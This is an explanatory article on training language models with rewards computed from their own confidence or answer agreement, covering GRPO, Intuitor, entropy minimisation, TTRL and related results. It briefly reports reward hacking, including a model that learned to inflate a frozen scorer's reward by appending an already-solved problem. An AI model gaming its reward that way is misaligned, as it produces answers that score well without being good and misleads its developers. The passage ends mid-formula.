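# Training language models on rewards they generate themselves

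## Where the reward comes from when a language model is trained by reinforcement

A large language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, which produces a base model, and then train it on instructions paired with good responses, which produces an instruct model. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, some procedure gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward has usually come from outside the model, from people who compared answers, from a list of known solutions, or from software that ran the model's code. In 2025 a family of methods began to compute it from the model itself, for instance from its confidence in an answer or from how often its answers agree.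 A self-generated reward needs no answer key and costs little, but because it depends on the model's own judgments, a model can score well by being consistently wrong.

### How a reward changes the model

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the other terms: the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the reward typically arrives only once, after the last token. One number must therefore guide changes to hundreds or thousands of token choices. Policy-gradient methods sample whole answers and compare each answer's reward with a baseline, roughly what the model earns on average. They then use the same difference, called the advantage, for every token in the answer, raising or lowering each token's probability in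 proportion to it.

PPO, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network of similar size to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and uses the group's own average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

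Suppose a model answers a question four times, and its samples end in 42, 36, 36 and 17. The correct answer is 42, so a checker with the answer key gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the first sample has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the first sample, including any bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer, and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other three. If two samples were correct, their advantages would be only +1 and the others' would be −1, so a correct sample has a larger advantage when correct samples are rarer. If all four samples are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term described below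 still has a gradient in that case.

Without the answer key, the same algorithm can instead give a reward of 1 to each sample that shares the group's most common answer. The rewards in the example then become 0, 1, 1 and 0, the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1, and training makes the correct answer less likely.

Two devices restrain these updates. Clipping limits how far a single batch can shift a token's probability. The KL penalty limits how far the model drifts over many batches. It subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning, from the objective. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an output and the reference model's, averaged over the trained model's own outputs. It is zero when the two models agree everywhere. *How Far Can Unsupervised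 RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result about this kind of objective. When the reward is 1 or 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every rewarded answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the only rewarded answer starts with a probability of 25%, it ends at 48% when β is 1 and above 99.9% when β is 0.1.

Published coefficients are smaller than that. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. At such settings, the penalty does more to slow the model's drift than to limit how far it drifts.

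Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each step. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39 (in natural logarithms), while one token at 97% and three at 1% each give 0.17. Reinforcement tends to lower entropy because it shifts probability toward whatever earned a reward. If the model always writes the same answer, GRPO has nothing to compare. Some training recipes therefore add a bonus for keeping entropy up, though Yang and colleagues report that its weight is hard to set well. The confidence rewards of 2025 instead encourage the model to lower entropy.

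### One attempt or many

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is. The two can move in opposite directions. For one problem with independent samples, pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that plugging a measured pass@1 into this formula consistently underestimates pass@k. A better estimate comes from drawing more than k samples and subtracting from 1 the chance that k of them, picked without replacement, would all be wrong.

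Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 98% to 50%. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they compared real models before and after reinforcement learning with rewards based on answer keys and tests, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could have inflated that lead, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest grade-school problems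 it had solved, and found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25.

*DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar result, that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not change pass@k. This does not always hold. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that raised both pass@1 and pass@256 across three model families, but it added a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so the new material came from outside the model. If an answer key alone mostly helps a model find the answers it could already find in fewer attempts, there is little reason to expect more from a reward computed without one.

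### Outside sources of reward, and the case for replacing them

Reinforcement learning was first used at large scale in language models to train them on human preferences. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred ones higher and then grades new answers in bulk. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the main alternative reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with a fixed check and gives a set reward if the answer passes and none otherwise. The check compares the final answer with a reference answer in mathematics and runs a test suite in programming. DeepSeek-AI used rewards of this kind, plus an equally weighted one for correct formatting, to raise a base model's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

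The same project also included tasks that no rule could grade. For general helpfulness, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model built on the same base model as R1. Even this prominent example of external verification therefore got part of its outside judgement from a model closely related to the one being trained. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce answers that score well without being good.

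There are three usual arguments for doing without external checks. First, expert labels are expensive, and stronger models need harder problems. Second, some tasks have no dependable checker; *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example. Third, as models reach or pass human expertise in a field, fewer people can grade them, which He and colleagues expect to make reliable labels increasingly infeasible. This third argument applies only to human graders. As the same paper observes, a compiler or a proof checker does not become less reliable when the model improves.

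The arguments also justify different uses. Cost justifies a cheap substitute where people could still spot-check the results. The other arguments apply where no checker exists or the model has outgrown its graders. Nobody can spot-check the results there, so a faulty reward could go unnoticed. Yet most of the experiments use school and competition mathematics, because answer keys let researchers measure what the model got right. That is a sensible way to study the methods, but it tests them where they are least needed.

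### What still comes from outside

Papers in this field often describe training as "without external supervision", but the phrase covers quite different setups. The table lists what each kind of reward still requires, with ordinary RLVR in the first row for comparison. Most rows follow the taxonomy of He and colleagues.

| Source of the reward | Questions | Reference answers | Program interpreter or proof checker | Text corpus | Separately trained judge |
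|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (comparison) | Supplied | Supplied, or tests | For code and proofs | No | No |
| The model's confidence | Supplied | No | No | No | No |
| Agreement among its samples | Supplied | No | No, but a rule for matching answers | No | No |
| Self-play, scored by agreement | Mostly model-written | No | No, but a rule for matching answers | No | No |
| Self-play, scored by running code | Model-written | From the interpreter | Yes | No | No |
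| Labels chosen for mutual consistency | Supplied | No | No | No | No |
| The model's own verdicts | Supplied | No | No | No | In some versions |
| Gain in predicting existing text | Cut from the text | The words that follow | No | Yes | No |

Supplied questions are a substantial outside contribution, even when no answers come with them. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no answers, but it trains on benchmark problems that people wrote to have one definite solution. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also starts from supplied questions without labels, and it supplies the prompt that asks the model to grade its own answers. The table also leaves out what the model learned in earlier training. Every model in the main experiments of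 Prabhudesai and colleagues was an instruct model, so training on curated responses had already shaped the confidence that later served as the reward.

The sharpest divide is in the interpreter column. He et al. call a reward "intrinsic" only if it comes solely from the model's own probabilities or samples, so they class self-play with a code interpreter as external, even though the model writes its own tasks. Running code in an interpreter can show that the model is wrong, but not whether a task was worth setting.

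### Novelty, certainty and the older methods

Rewards generated by the learner itself are older than language models. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) rewarded an agent for surprise in games where points are rare. A network predicted features of the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and the squared error of that prediction was the reward. With no other reward, the agent got through a good part of the first level of Super Mario Bros. Other methods of the period rewarded reaching novel states. Their known weakness was noise, since a television showing static never becomes predictable and a naively curious agent would keep watching it. Most of the 2025 methods for language models do the reverse and reward confidence. Prabhudesai and colleagues, who include Pathak, note that exploration methods mostly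 maximise entropy whereas theirs minimises it. Yang and colleagues suggest that confidence may be the more natural signal for a pretrained model, for which novelty is hard to define. However, the curious agent's reward comes from comparing its prediction with the screen the game actually produces next, and a reward for confidence involves no such comparison.

A closer precursor is semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) added a penalty, with weight λ, on the entropy of the classifier's predictions for the unlabelled data to the usual fit on labelled data. Pushing those predictions toward certainty helps when the classes form well-separated clusters, because the boundary between classes then falls in the gaps between clusters. Self-training, in which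 a classifier labels the examples it is sure of and learns from those pseudo-labels as if they were true, is the case λ = 1. Later work applied entropy minimisation at test time, and Prabhudesai and colleagues name one such method, Tent, as the nearest relative of their own. The gains in the 2004 paper were modest. Across 75 artificial set-ups, the average error fell from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% when every label was known. When the clusters were unrelated to the labels, cross-validation set λ close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labelled data alone. A small number of true labels was therefore enough to determine how far to trust the model's certainty. Confidence and majority-vote rewards also push the model toward certainty, but they use no labels, so nothing in the objective can lower λ.

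## Rewarding the model's own confidence

A language model computes next-token probabilities whenever it writes, so measuring its confidence in an answer takes little extra computation. In May 2025 three groups posted papers that used such a measure as the only reward, and others soon followed. The methods differ mainly in how they turn thousands of next-token distributions into one number.

### Four measures of confidence

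In the table, V is the vocabulary size and n is the number of tokens in the answer. The model's probability for token j at a given position is p_j, and its probability for the token it wrote at position t is p(y_t).

| Reward | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | −(1/V) Σ_j log(V · p_j), averaged over positions | Pushing unlikely tokens closer to zero |
| Negative token entropy | Σ_j p_j log p_j, averaged or summed over positions | Concentrating probability on a few tokens |
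| Length-normalised log-probability | (1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t) | Writing tokens the model rates as likely |
| Raw sequence probability | p(y_1) × p(y_2) × … × p(y_n) | Writing likely tokens, and fewer of them |

Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability, to the model's distribution. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a self-certainty of 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and an entropy of 0.94 nats. The flatter distribution (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) has a self-certainty of 0.12 and an entropy of 1.28. The first distribution is more confident by both measures.

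Self-certainty and entropy can also change by very different amounts. If (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) changes to (0.7, 0.15, 0.14, 0.01), self-certainty nearly doubles, to 0.82, while entropy falls only to 0.86. Entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty counts all tokens equally. Qwen2.5, the Alibaba model family used in most of these experiments, has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Its self-certainty therefore depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities are for tokens it would never have written anyway.

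The two probability measures use only the probabilities of the tokens written. A 100-token answer whose tokens each had a probability of 90% has a raw probability of about 1 in 38,000, and a 200-token answer of the same kind has one of about 1 in 1.4 billion. The length-normalised score is −0.105 for both. Without improving the answer, the model can raise its raw probability by writing less, or its length-normalised score by padding with predictable text.

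### Intuitor

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, changed only the reward in GRPO and named the resulting method Intuitor. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, without using the solutions. The model writes seven answers to each problem. Each answer's reward is its self-certainty averaged over all positions, instead of the 1 or 0 that an answer key would supply. Each update covers 128 problems, with a KL coefficient of 0.005.

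When confidence scores replace the answer key, even a group of seven answers that are all right or all wrong produces an update, because the scores almost never tie. With an answer key, the model learns nothing from such groups. If all seven answers are wrong, Intuitor reinforces the one with the highest confidence score.

The current version of the model scores the answers, so the reward changes during training. When a frozen copy of the base model scored them instead, the model being trained learned by about the hundredth update to inflate its score by adding an already solved problem to the end of its answer.

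GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH500 is a 500-problem test set from MATH. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict a given program's output. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model, in percent, were as follows.

| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
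| GRPO with true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Rewarding self-certainty improved mathematics scores by about three-quarters as much as rewarding correct answers did. Zhao and colleagues report that training on mathematics with correct answers slightly lowered scores on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, while training on mathematics with Intuitor raised them by 65% in relative terms. They suggest that rewarding the whole answer teaches more general habits than rewarding only its last line.

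The evidence for better transfer is mixed. The 65% gain amounts to 6 points, and it depends on the KL coefficient. The researchers tried four values with Intuitor, and two of them produced LiveCodeBench scores of 8.1 and 9.0, no better than the untrained model. The advantage disappeared at larger sizes, where GRPO with true answers and Intuitor scored 20.0 and 19.0 on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 29.6 and 30.0 on the 14-billion one. On CRUXEval-O, Intuitor kept a lead of about 4 points at both sizes. When the researchers trained the 3B model with Intuitor on programming problems instead of mathematics, it reached the same 15.3 on LiveCodeBench, so what the model learns probably has little to do with either subject.

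Before training, the 1.5B model answered only 0.2% of GSM8K problems correctly because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training with Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%, and training with rewards based on the correct answers raised it to 74.7%. A model cannot learn that much arithmetic from 7,500 problems without solutions, so it probably learned mostly to respond to the prompt. The 7B model also started below the 3B model from the same family, scoring 55.3% on GSM8K and 2.6% on LiveCodeBench. These results suggest that much of the untrained models' poor performance came from a poor fit between model and prompt.

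The gains also came early. After ten updates, the 3B model trained with Intuitor scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH, slightly above its final scores. The same model trained with true answers scored 75.8% and 59.6% at that point. A reward that mainly teaches a model to write coherent, complete answers would produce this kind of quick rise.

### Rewards for low entropy and high probability

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used a larger set of questions and a model already specialised in mathematics. Their method, EM-RL, has two forms. One rewards an answer with the negative sum of its token entropies, the other with the logarithm of its raw probability. The two rewards have the same average over everything the model might write, but they rank individual answers differently. If the model is confident in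 one token but happens to pick an unlikely one instead, the log-probability drops sharply while the entropy at that step stays low.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics questions and a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 coding questions, with four samples per question. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 42.9% with the entropy reward and to 41.6% with the log-probability reward. With true answers, GRPO reached 42.1% and RLOO, a closely related method, reached 43.9%. On two coding benchmarks, the average rose from 22.3% to 27.0% with the entropy reward, while the methods that used answers reached 25.4% and 27.5%. The researchers used a validation set to decide when to stop each run. If they measured accuracy on that set, as is usual, the runs without labels still depended on a few known answers.

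The mathematics average still reached 40.2% without reinforcement learning, when Agarwal and colleagues simply adjusted the weights to lower the entropy of the model's own text. This took one sample per question and about a thirteenth of the computation. The coding average hardly moved, at 22.8%. Lowering entropy while the model was answering, with no training, added about 2 points to the mathematics average of two Qwen instruct models, which had less to gain because they already answered prompts properly.

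Prabhudesai and colleagues also reward negative entropy, in a method they call RENT (reinforcement learning via entropy minimization). They report improvements for Qwen and Mistral models on GSM8K, MATH500, AIME, AMC (another American competition) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, used the smallest training set of the group. Their method, RLSC, aims to maximise the expected probability of the model's own answer, Σ p(y)², which is the chance that two independent samples are identical word for word. For a model with three possible answers, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that chance would be 0.38. It would be 1 if the model always gave the same answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 steps on the AIME 2024 questions, with 16 samples per question. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on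 MATH500, from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva, and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024.

The AIME figure is a rise from 4 to 8 correct answers out of 30, on the same questions the model had trained on without labels. It is also unclear whether confidence drove the gains. A 300-token solution with a typical token probability of 90% has a raw probability of about 2 in 100 trillion. The version of the method that Li and colleagues found more stable weights each sample by its raw probability plus a constant such as 0.1. The constant is so much larger than the probability that every long answer receives practically the same weight, however confident the model was.

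The two papers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also report different starting scores on MATH500. In one, the model rose from 43.8% to 70.8% after training, and in the other from 51.4% to 72.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the original model often fails to function properly under their direct evaluation. Changing the test procedure moves the starting score by about 8 points but the final score by only about 2, so part of the reported gain comes from fixing such failures.

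*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (ICML 2026) reports substantial gains in mathematics, logic and coding from about ten training steps on one unlabelled example. To rule out that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining, the researchers pretrained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on text that excluded them. One question contains almost no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from abilities the model already had. Lowering entropy may not be necessary. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines why raising it also improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's performance on MATH500.

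### When confidence tracks correctness

All of these methods rely on the assumption that a model is right more often when it is confident. This is reasonable because a model that has seen many similar problems tends to put high probability on the standard next step, which is usually correct. On unfamiliar questions, it spreads its probability more widely. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on how competent the model already is at the task.

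Agarwal and colleagues tested the limits of that assumption. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same mathematics questions, RLOO with true answers raised MATH500 from 40.6% to 52.0%, while the entropy reward reached only 41.0%. On Minerva, the entropy reward lowered the score from 22.4% to 19.1%. They also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read statements about a person's values and predict whether that person would agree with a new one. It stayed at about 66% with every variant of their method. The model's confidence on this task probably reflects what people generally say, which is a poor guide to one individual. Rewarding confidence can still improve a Llama model, however. Intuitor raised the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 43.6% to 47.6% on MATH500, compared with 49.4% for training with true answers.

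Confidence could correlate well with accuracy because it is high on easy problems and low on hard ones, yet fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same problem. GRPO subtracts the average reward of each problem's group of answers, so it can use only differences in confidence between answers to the same problem.

Zhao and colleagues found that training raised their model's self-certainty in everything it wrote on MATH500. Self-certainty was higher for right answers than for wrong ones, by a wider margin than after training with true answers. They presented this as evidence that the model could better tell its own correct and incorrect answers apart. But their evaluations take one answer per problem, so the right and wrong answers come from different problems, and difficulty could account for part of the gap.

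The result also does not show better calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Self-certainty is not a probability, so it cannot be checked this way, and the researchers did not measure calibration error. A model can get better at ranking its answers while becoming more overconfident.

Testing the second kind of information directly requires many answers to the same question. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test without training any models. They sampled 32 or 64 answers per question, picked the one with the highest self-certainty, and compared the accuracy of these picks with that of an average sample. The table shows the results for three of the models they tested. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. τ²-Bench tests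 whether a model can complete multi-step tasks with tools.

| Accuracy (%), average sample → most self-certain sample | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4 → 73.3 | 77.2 → 79.5 | 25.9 → 18.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27.5 → 43.3 | 40.3 → 40.0 | 26.5 → 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 → 70.0 | 81.2 → 80.3 | 54.9 → 57.0 |

Picking the most confident answer sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes does harm. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to the level at which confidence is measured. When a model copies out a calculation, it assigns high probability to each digit even if its confidence in the choice of calculation is low, and a long answer contains many such digits. They also found that uncertainty in correct answers tended to come early, while the model was choosing an approach, whereas in wrong answers it lingered towards the end. Choosing the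 answer whose uncertain stretches came earliest raised Qwen3-14B to 35.0% on τ²-Bench and 76.7% on AIME. Although an average over the whole answer weights the beginning and end equally, Prabhudesai and colleagues also found in their training runs that higher accuracy went with lower entropy near the end, especially in the final result, but hardly at all with lower entropy in the opening tokens.

### Revised signals in 2026

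In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep self-certainty but stop averaging it over the whole answer. In their run of Intuitor on Qwen3-1.7B, mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73% to zero. They then trained separate models on only part of each answer's confidence scores. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens gave fast early gains that later faded, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the improvement.

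Their method, SIF, therefore checks whether one answer is more confident than another throughout. It sorts each answer's tokens by self-certainty and averages the scores in ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced from the most certain to the least. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, so a few extremely confident passages are not enough to win, even though they can raise an overall average. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the others (six of seven in a full group of eight) and 0 otherwise. Training excludes answers shorter than 550 tokens and groups in which every reward is the same.

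Lu and colleagues trained three small models on MATH and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The Intuitor and GRPO figures come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, while the SIF figures come from the end of training.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | SIF | GRPO with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
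| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

SIF beat Intuitor everywhere, and on the two Qwen models it also beat training with the answer key. Confidence cannot contain more information about which answers are correct than the answer key does, so the second result must have another cause, such as the choice of which answers enter training or the settings of the GRPO run. The length rule alone does not explain it, since adding the rule to Intuitor in a separate comparison raised final accuracy only from 62.7% to 65.2%, while SIF reached 72.7%. The researchers also report that the answers SIF keeps for training are 2 to 5 points more accurate than the full batch, but that figure combines rewarded and unrewarded answers, so it does not measure how often the reward goes to a correct one. Accuracy on the training batches fell from 75% to 71% by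 the end of SIF's run, a much slower decline than Intuitor's.

Another approach uses confidence alongside true answers. Zhao and colleagues first tried averaging Intuitor's advantages with those from true answers, which did slightly worse than true answers alone. Using the two in turn worked better. One pass over the data with Intuitor followed by one with true answers reached 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with true answers.

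In *Momentum for Reasoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) use an answer key to reward confidence in right answers and penalize it in wrong ones. They had found that late in ordinary training with an answer key, the model became more confident at key decision points in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Their method, ISPO, adds two terms to the usual reward of 1 or 0. The first is based on how much the written reasoning raises the model's per-token log-probability for its final answer, compared with answering straight away. ISPO adds half this amount when the answer is right and subtracts half when it is wrong. If the reasoning raises the log-probability by 0.4, a correct answer scores 1.2 and a wrong one −0.2. The second term applies to the 5–10% of tokens where the model is uncertain and training has already shifted its probabilities. It rewards confidence there in right answers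 and uncertainty in wrong ones.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ISPO averaged 55.4% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for GRPO. Chen and colleagues took the GRPO figure from earlier publications, so some of the gap may come from differences in training data or testing. Their comparisons among versions of ISPO are more informative. The average fell to 48.0% when the token-level term treated right and wrong answers alike, so most of that term's benefit depended on knowing which answers were correct.

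When every answer in a group is wrong, Intuitor reinforces the most confident one, while ISPO favours answers the model remained unsure about. ISPO needs an external check to establish that the whole group is wrong, so it only works on problems that already have a checker.

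## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

A model can write every token of an answer with high confidence and still end on the wrong number. Another family of rewards compares final answers and ignores token probabilities. If a model attempts a problem many times, the number it reaches most often is usually more likely to be correct than the result of any one attempt. Developers had long used such votes to choose among sampled answers without training the model. In April 2025 two groups used this agreement as a training reward.

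### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on the same questions that would later test them, without the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), repeats these steps for each question:

1. The model writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one.
3. The most frequent result becomes the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer.
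4. An answer earns 1 if its result matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 answers.

Each time a question is repeated, a new vote among the updated model's answers determines the pseudo-label, so the label can change. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, with 10 passes through the questions of MATH500, 30 through AMC and 80 through the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The table shows pass@1 in percent for five of their models.

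| Before → after TTRL | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

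The mathematics scores rose by 5 to 40 points, while GPQA scores rose or fell by less than 5. GPQA offers four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%, which is what the smallest model scored before training. A model can learn little from a vote among guesses. TTRL also helped a Llama model that DeepSeek had already trained heavily for reasoning, raising its AIME score from 51.7% to 69.2%. It did not help Mistral-Nemo, whose AIME score went from 0.8% to 0.

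The models trained on the test questions, so their scores could reflect adjustment to those questions alone. Zuo and colleagues therefore took copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had each trained on one benchmark and tested them on the others, where accuracy also rose.

They also split MATH500 into its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest, which the researchers attributed to the model knowing too little to learn from the hard ones. Part of the gain on the easiest problems probably came from the model learning to end its answers sooner, since writing for too long can lose marks even on problems it is able to solve. Before training, it scored lower on the easiest problems than on the middle level, where it scored 36.3%. Its answers to the easiest problems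 averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and fell to an average of 624 after training.

TTRL trained models to be more accurate than their own initial majority votes, even though those votes supplied the first labels. On AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were over 20 points more accurate than a vote over 16 answers from the untrained model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also beat its own initial 64-answer vote on every benchmark tested. On MATH500, its progress stayed close to that of a copy trained on the same test questions with the true answers. New votes can be more accurate than old ones as the model improves, and what it learns from one question can help with another. The initial vote's accuracy may also have been artificially low if many of the early answers never reached a final result.

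Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, examined results on individual problems using instruct models, which can already finish an answer. They listed the MATH500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved by majority vote at the start, then trained it with their own variant of the method. The trained model solved about 90% of those problems and some new ones. For this model, training mostly raised the accuracy of single answers to that of the original majority vote.

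### How a wrong label can give mostly right rewards

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial majority votes were right for only 37% of AIME 2024 questions, yet training on them worked. Zuo and colleagues explain this with what they call reward accuracy, the share of samples that receive the same reward from the majority vote as they would from the true answer.

Suppose the true answer is 20 and eight samples end in 12, 12, 20, 7, 9, 15, 3 and 31. The pseudo-label is 12, so the two samples ending in 12 earn 1 instead of 0, and the sample ending in 20 earns 0 instead of 1. The other five correctly earn 0, so the reward accuracy is five out of eight, or 63%.

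This depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If the samples end in 12 five times, 20 twice and 7 once, only the sample ending in 7 gets the correct reward, and reward accuracy falls to 13%. The table adds a case where the majority is right, and shows the advantages GRPO would compute from each set of rewards.

| Final answers (true answer 20) | Pseudo-label | Right rewards | Advantage of each majority sample | Advantage of each sample ending in 20 |
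|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 20, 7, 9, 15, 3, 31 | 12 | 5 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 20, 20, 7 | 12 | 1 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 20, 20, 20, 12, 12, 7, 9, 15 | 20 | 8 of 8 | +1.29 | +1.29 |

On AIME 2024, the model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of samples on average. Reward accuracy began at 92% and stayed above 75% throughout training, although label accuracy rarely passed 50%. Zuo and colleagues add that a weaker model can have more accurate rewards, because it makes more mistakes and most of them correctly earn 0.

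However, reward accuracy overstates how much a model can learn from such rewards. The untrained model got about 13% of its AIME answers right, so a rule that gave every sample 0 would have had a reward accuracy of about 87%, yet the model would have learned nothing from it under GRPO. When the pseudo-label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. The advantages of the samples ending in 12 add up to 3.5 in the first row of the table and 3.9 in the second, so scattered errors only slightly weaken the push toward the wrong answer. They mainly reduce the harm to the correct answer, whose advantages add up to −0.6 in the first row and −2.6 in the second. The model still has to learn anything useful from questions where the vote is right.

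*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) argues that labelling answers as correct amplifies noise when the majority is weak. Its method accepts a majority answer as correct only under strict conditions, and otherwise relies more on marking answers as wrong.

### Errors that more samples can and cannot fix

A majority vote can be wrong because the batch of samples was unlucky or because the model favours a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues separate these two causes in their reliability analysis. They define the population majority as the answer the model would give most often if sampled indefinitely. The sampled majority is the most common answer in an actual batch, and it may differ from the population majority.

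For questions with only two possible answers, the researchers prove how fast the difference shrinks. If the model is right with probability ρ and writes m independent answers, the chance that the sampled majority differs from the population majority is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

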